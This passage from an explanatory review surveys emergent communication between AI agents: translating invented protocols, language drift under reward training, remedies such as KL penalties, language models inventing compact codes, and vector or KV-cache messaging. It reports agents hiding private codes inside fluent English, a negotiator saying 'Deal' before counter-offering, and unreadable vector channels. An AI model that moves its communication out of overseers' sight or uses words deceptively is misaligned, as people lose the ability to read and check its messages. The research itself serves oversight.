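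Translators of emergent protocols face a similar choice. A system trained to produce captions scores well if it writes what a person would say about the photograph, whether or not the message contained that information. The invented mouse is a visible example. If the message had been about the angle of the light, a caption about a table and a laptop might still have scored well while revealing nothing about the protocol.

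*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that good grading alone cannot rule this problem out. A training method that does not favour one sufficiently capable agent over another cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every grade during training is correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Emergent protocols often violate this assumption, and the paper leaves that case, known as ontology mismatch, to future work.

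*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a hypothetical "ontology translation", a linear map from a model's features to a person's. With it, a person could in principle understand the model's representations well enough to judge its behaviour. But the map only produces features that the person already has, so it loses anything in the model that does not contribute to one of them.

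### When no human phrase fits

All of these methods depend on a world that agents and people share. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (Downey, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to translation between human languages. A translation model played a referential game in two languages, so that sentences in both became tied to the same images. In one version of the game, the average BLEU score for English and Nepali rose from 3.60 to 4.14. In another, the average for English and Sinhala fell almost to zero, so shared images did not reliably align the languages.

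Even in a shared world, people may not have a phrase that produces the right belief. The earlier discussion of compositionality used four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Suppose the sender uses one message for both the red circle and the blue square. Each of the words "red", "circle", "blue" and "square" rules out one of those two objects, so each has an infinite divergence. "An object" fits all four objects and has a divergence of ln 2. Belief matching would therefore choose "an object", which doesn't help the listener tell the four objects apart.

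The divergence, 0.69, is the same as for translating "hexagon" as "many", although "many" ruled out one of the three shapes. The difference shows when each translation is compared with saying nothing. For the hexagon, saying nothing has a divergence of ln 3, or 1.10, and "many" reduces it to 0.69. For the message about the red circle and the blue square, none of the available words reduces the divergence. If "an object" were not on the list of phrases, the program would still return one of the others, and a reader who saw only the translation would have no warning that it was wrong.

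A longer phrase can solve this problem, since "red circle or blue square" is an exact translation. In any game with a fixed set of referents, one can translate a message exactly by listing everything it covers. But if the list contains hundreds of photographs with nothing obvious in common, it does not help a person predict whether another photograph belongs on it.

Some messages combine things that people would say separately. In the drone task described earlier, Chauhan and Bera found that the drone's symbols carried roughly equal amounts of information about which sector held the goal and which way the ground vehicle had to steer, plus a little about distance and elapsed time. A one-to-one dictionary could translate such a symbol as "the goal is in the north" or "turn left", but either translation would capture only part of it.

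Other messages may describe something people cannot perceive. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and the language of sperm whales, which find their way by echolocation. When the whales discuss what they sense, her best translation may be "(something about echolocation)". This is a poor translation, but readers can at least see from it that something is missing, which they could not see from a fluent caption with an invented mouse.

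## What changes when agents start from human language?

One way to get readable messages is to train agents on human language first and then reward them for a task. This approach has partly displaced *from scratch* methods. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey, links the recent interest in agents built on large language models to invented protocols' problems with generalisation, scale and tying symbols to the world. But the task reward still does not favour readable messages, so during the second stage of training the agents' messages may move away from ordinary human usage, which researchers call language drift.

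### The Facebook negotiation experiment

The best-known case comes from Facebook. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had agents bargain in English over a handful of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. Training had two stages:

1. A network learned to imitate people by predicting the words in 5,808 negotiations between human volunteers paid for the task.
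2. One copy of the network then negotiated with another, and REINFORCE made the words that led to good deals more likely.

When both copies learned from reward, their language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one copy and gave the learning copy one update on the human dialogues after every four updates on reward.

With these precautions, the messages stayed close to English. Perplexity, which measures how badly the network predicts what people wrote, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The reward-trained agent scored 7.1 points against an agent trained only to imitate people, which scored 4.2. It did worse than the imitator when negotiating with people, scoring 4.3 points where the imitator scored 4.7, partly because more people walked away without a deal.

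A version that also planned ahead did better, but it often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, so these English phrases no longer meant that the agent agreed. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human dialogues that people rarely kept negotiating after these phrases.

The garbled English that made the experiment famous comes from an exchange between two agents, Bob and Alice, that is not in the paper. The agents repeated English words in ungrammatical strings. According to BOOM's timeline of the coverage, *how the story of facebook shutting its ai*, the paper appeared on 16 June 2017 and the website Co.Design published the exchange on 14 July. Two weeks later, much of the press was reporting that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected examples,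 including an Australian broadcaster's "artificial intelligence emergency".

The researchers gave a less dramatic explanation. Lewis said they stopped the exchanges because "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", The Independent reported. His colleague Dhruv Batra told Fast Company that the agents had no reward for sticking to English, a remark repeated in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a spokesperson said the team had not set out to study the invented language. The paper supports this account, since it had described both the divergence and the frozen partner four weeks before the story broke.

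### Losing grammar and losing meaning

To measure drift, researchers need to know what a message should mean. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used a translation game for this, in which a sender turned a French sentence into English and a receiver turned the English into German. Both agents first learned from human translations. The sender's reward then depended on the probability the receiver assigned to the correct German sentence.

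The table shows BLEU scores against human translations. In the last three rows, the agents also received rewards for messages that fit a photograph of the scene, for messages to which a language model assigns high probability, or for both.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the receiver keeps learning | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
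| Task reward and photograph | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task reward, language model and photograph | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost 15. When only the receiver learned, the German still gained 6 points, so most of the improvement did not require drift.

Some messages became ungrammatical. One message about an old man looking at a table ended in a long run of the word "table" and had no word for "man", yet the German translation correctly included "Mann". Other messages used real words with new meanings. In one run, the sender wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human version had "child", and in the published examples the receiver's translations of these messages used "Kind" (German for "child"). Changed meanings are more likely to mislead a reader, who can see that "table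 table table" is broken but has no reason to suspect that "punk" means "child".

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, call the loss of grammar structural drift and the change in word meanings semantic drift. They add pragmatic drift, in which a message is fluent and true but the receiver infers more from it than a person would. To isolate pragmatic drift, they had a speaker agent choose among human-written captions for a cartoon scene to help a listener tell it from a similar scene. When the reward changed only how the speaker chose, the listener agent it trained with picked the right scene 88 per cent of the time, and people did so 92 per cent of the time. When the reward also changed both agents' vision, the listener agent's success rate rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88.

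In one round, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat" although Mike wore a hat in both scenes. People could only guess which scene it described, but the partner chose correctly. The pair might have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat or a darker image, so a transcript entirely in correct English can contain a private code.

### Remedies for drift

Lee and colleagues' language-model reward mostly repaired grammar. When the human English contained the word "to", the sender produced it 22 per cent of the time under the task reward alone and 55 per cent with the language model. For nouns, the figure rose only from 38 to 39 per cent. A language model can measure how likely a sentence is in English, but not whether it matches what is being described. In the paper's example, two agents say "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. Adding the photographs raised the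 figure for nouns to 43 per cent, and the researchers found no substitutions like "punk" in the runs they examined.

Another common remedy penalises the speaker for moving away from the model it started as. Training then maximises

R − β · D_KL( current speaker ‖ original speaker )

where R is the task reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original speaker was trained to caption images, this protects meaning as well as grammar, because the penalty compares what the two speakers would say about the same image.

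Lazaridou and colleagues compared this penalty with other methods. Guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

| How the speaker learned | Success with training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
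| Reward selects from a frozen model's captions | 83% | 86% |

The penalty reduced drift, but people still understood the speaker less well than one that had never received a reward. Mixing captions into the reward training, as Lewis and colleagues had done with dialogues, had the same shortcoming. Only the method in the table's last row improved on plain captioning. In that method, the captioning model wrote 20 candidate sentences and the reward trained only a separate component that chose among them, so the reward could not change how the sentences were written.

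Freezing the listener also helps in some cases. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) explains that a frozen listener cannot adapt to the speaker's innovations. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments, freezing the listener raised people's success with the penalised speaker from 69 to 75 per cent, but lowered their success with the speaker that learned from captions and reward together from 71 to 68 per cent.

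In the translation game, the constraints on English improved the German too. But Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that keeping language readable must eventually reduce reward. They study single models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for the final answer, but messages between agents are in a similar position when only the outcome is rewarded. They prove that such training permits unlimited drift, while imitation keeps drift within a fixed bound. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

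The second result is weaker than it sounds, because Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. The proof assumes that people give every possible answer at least occasionally. A model that reasoned in perfect English would therefore count as drifting without limit as its wrong answers became rarer. Sullivan and Koller reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, human-like reasoning that leads to right answers must have changed its meaning. Their proof does not show how much reward a model would lose under a given cap. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, as practical evidence. A penalty on mixing made its text easier to read but lowered its performance.

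### Human words throughout training

Agents can also keep learning human words throughout their training on a task. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a program that used a tiny language to describe what each agent saw, such as the direction of a prey. The agents learned to produce and interpret these descriptions while learning from reward how to act. In all five tasks, they ended up outperforming agents that invented their own vector messages, and they sent only 1.19 words at a time on average.

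Better communication only partly explained the improvement. Agents that learned the descriptions but could not send messages still did better than agents with neither, so the descriptions also taught them what to notice. People could read the agents' messages, and the agents could understand messages that people wrote. When the researchers inserted a message that prey was to the north, the agents moved north more often. Teams assembled from separate training runs were only moderately less successful. But the language had words only for things its designers already considered important, so it could not reveal a concept that they had not thought of.

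Larger vocabularies can work as well. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a version of *Among Us*, in which a crew must identify a hidden impostor through discussion. They rewarded messages that made the other crew members more confident about who the impostor really was, a stricter standard than the earlier reward for influence of any kind. The crew won twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning, and its messages included recognisable accusations backed by evidence. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained agents to act on messages written by language models, and the agents could handle unfamiliar phrasings.

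### Language models that invent codes

Language models can also play signalling games that forbid ordinary words. In *From Signals to Structure*, the sender had to identify one of four candidates, drawn from eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The models' weights did not change, so they could learn only from a record of recent rounds and, in some versions, a private notebook. With 25 possible messages, agents with a notebook succeeded 87 per cent of the time late in the game, and those without one 75 per cent. With only eight messages for the eight objects, both groups succeeded 54 per cent of the time, because it was hard to recover if two objects shared a message early on.

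Most of the codes were holistic, but one sender's notebook contained a dictionary in English, which no agent trained from scratch could supply: "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square". Even a translation based on such a dictionary might stop working, since some senders reassigned messages to different objects mid-game. *Searching for Structure* (2024) found that language models' codes became more structured through play and easier for other models to learn when passed on, though not necessarily in a human-like way.

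In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), language models could use English, but every character they sent used up time. One agent could see and treat a sick alien, and another knew the treatments. With 2,000 characters per round, models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded 92 per cent of the time and had no need to depart from English. With 150, they mostly failed, and the pairs that did best had invented compact codes. They invented these codes only when they could discuss their performance between rounds without a length limit.

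One pair of agents used "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone near all six faces of the alien, starting from the left. Average perplexity under an English language model was about 1,700 when agents had the tight limit and discussions, compared with 320 when they had neither. High perplexity means the messages looked little like English, but parts of them could still be understandable. In "@L12gA", for example, "L", "12" and "g" appear to stand for "left", "12 seconds" and "gentle". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would still struggle to decode such messages without time and context. Reading the discussions in which the agents settled their codes would presumably help.

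New agents could learn the codes from examples of their use, without seeing those discussions, but results varied widely. One pair's success rose from 85 to 97 per cent after a newcomer replaced one member, while another's fell from 94 to 55. Newcomers sometimes asked what a symbol meant or asked for a plain version. Weaker models that never invented a code could still partly learn one.

Language models start these games with concepts learned from human language. Agents that never saw human language have to form the categories as well as the signals, so the readable codes that language models develop are weak evidence about how those agents communicate.

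### Messages made of vectors

Language models can communicate without words. As a model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each token, known as keys and values, and uses them when it produces later tokens. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system in which one agent passes this whole store, the KV cache, to the next, which continues as if it had done the earlier processing itself. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of the same model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned conversion.

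The main gain is speed, because the sender does not have to write a message and the receiver does not have to read it. In *Think Before You Speak* (2026), receivers began their answers up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report communication 8.5 times faster than text, along with more accurate answers when the two agents had different information.

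The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *KVMARK* reports consistent gains over text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming, but *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which vector messages matched text but never beat it. Higher accuracy would not prove that a message's content helped. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* separates the effect of the right message from that of a message taken from another example. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that these effects can switch between helping and hurting as model size changes.

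When language models exchange vectors instead of text, an outsider can no longer read the exchange. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* reports that deployed systems of several language models still communicate only through text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* warns that vectors may contain sensitive information even though people cannot read them, and does not count its own trained channels as an emergent language. *Beyond tokens* (2026) makes a similar distinction, because these systems reuse what large models have already learned, whereas agents in emergent-language research typically learn their messages along with the task. A translator could therefore compare a language model's vectors with text written by the same model, which was not possible for CommNet's agents because they exchanged vectors but never wrote text.
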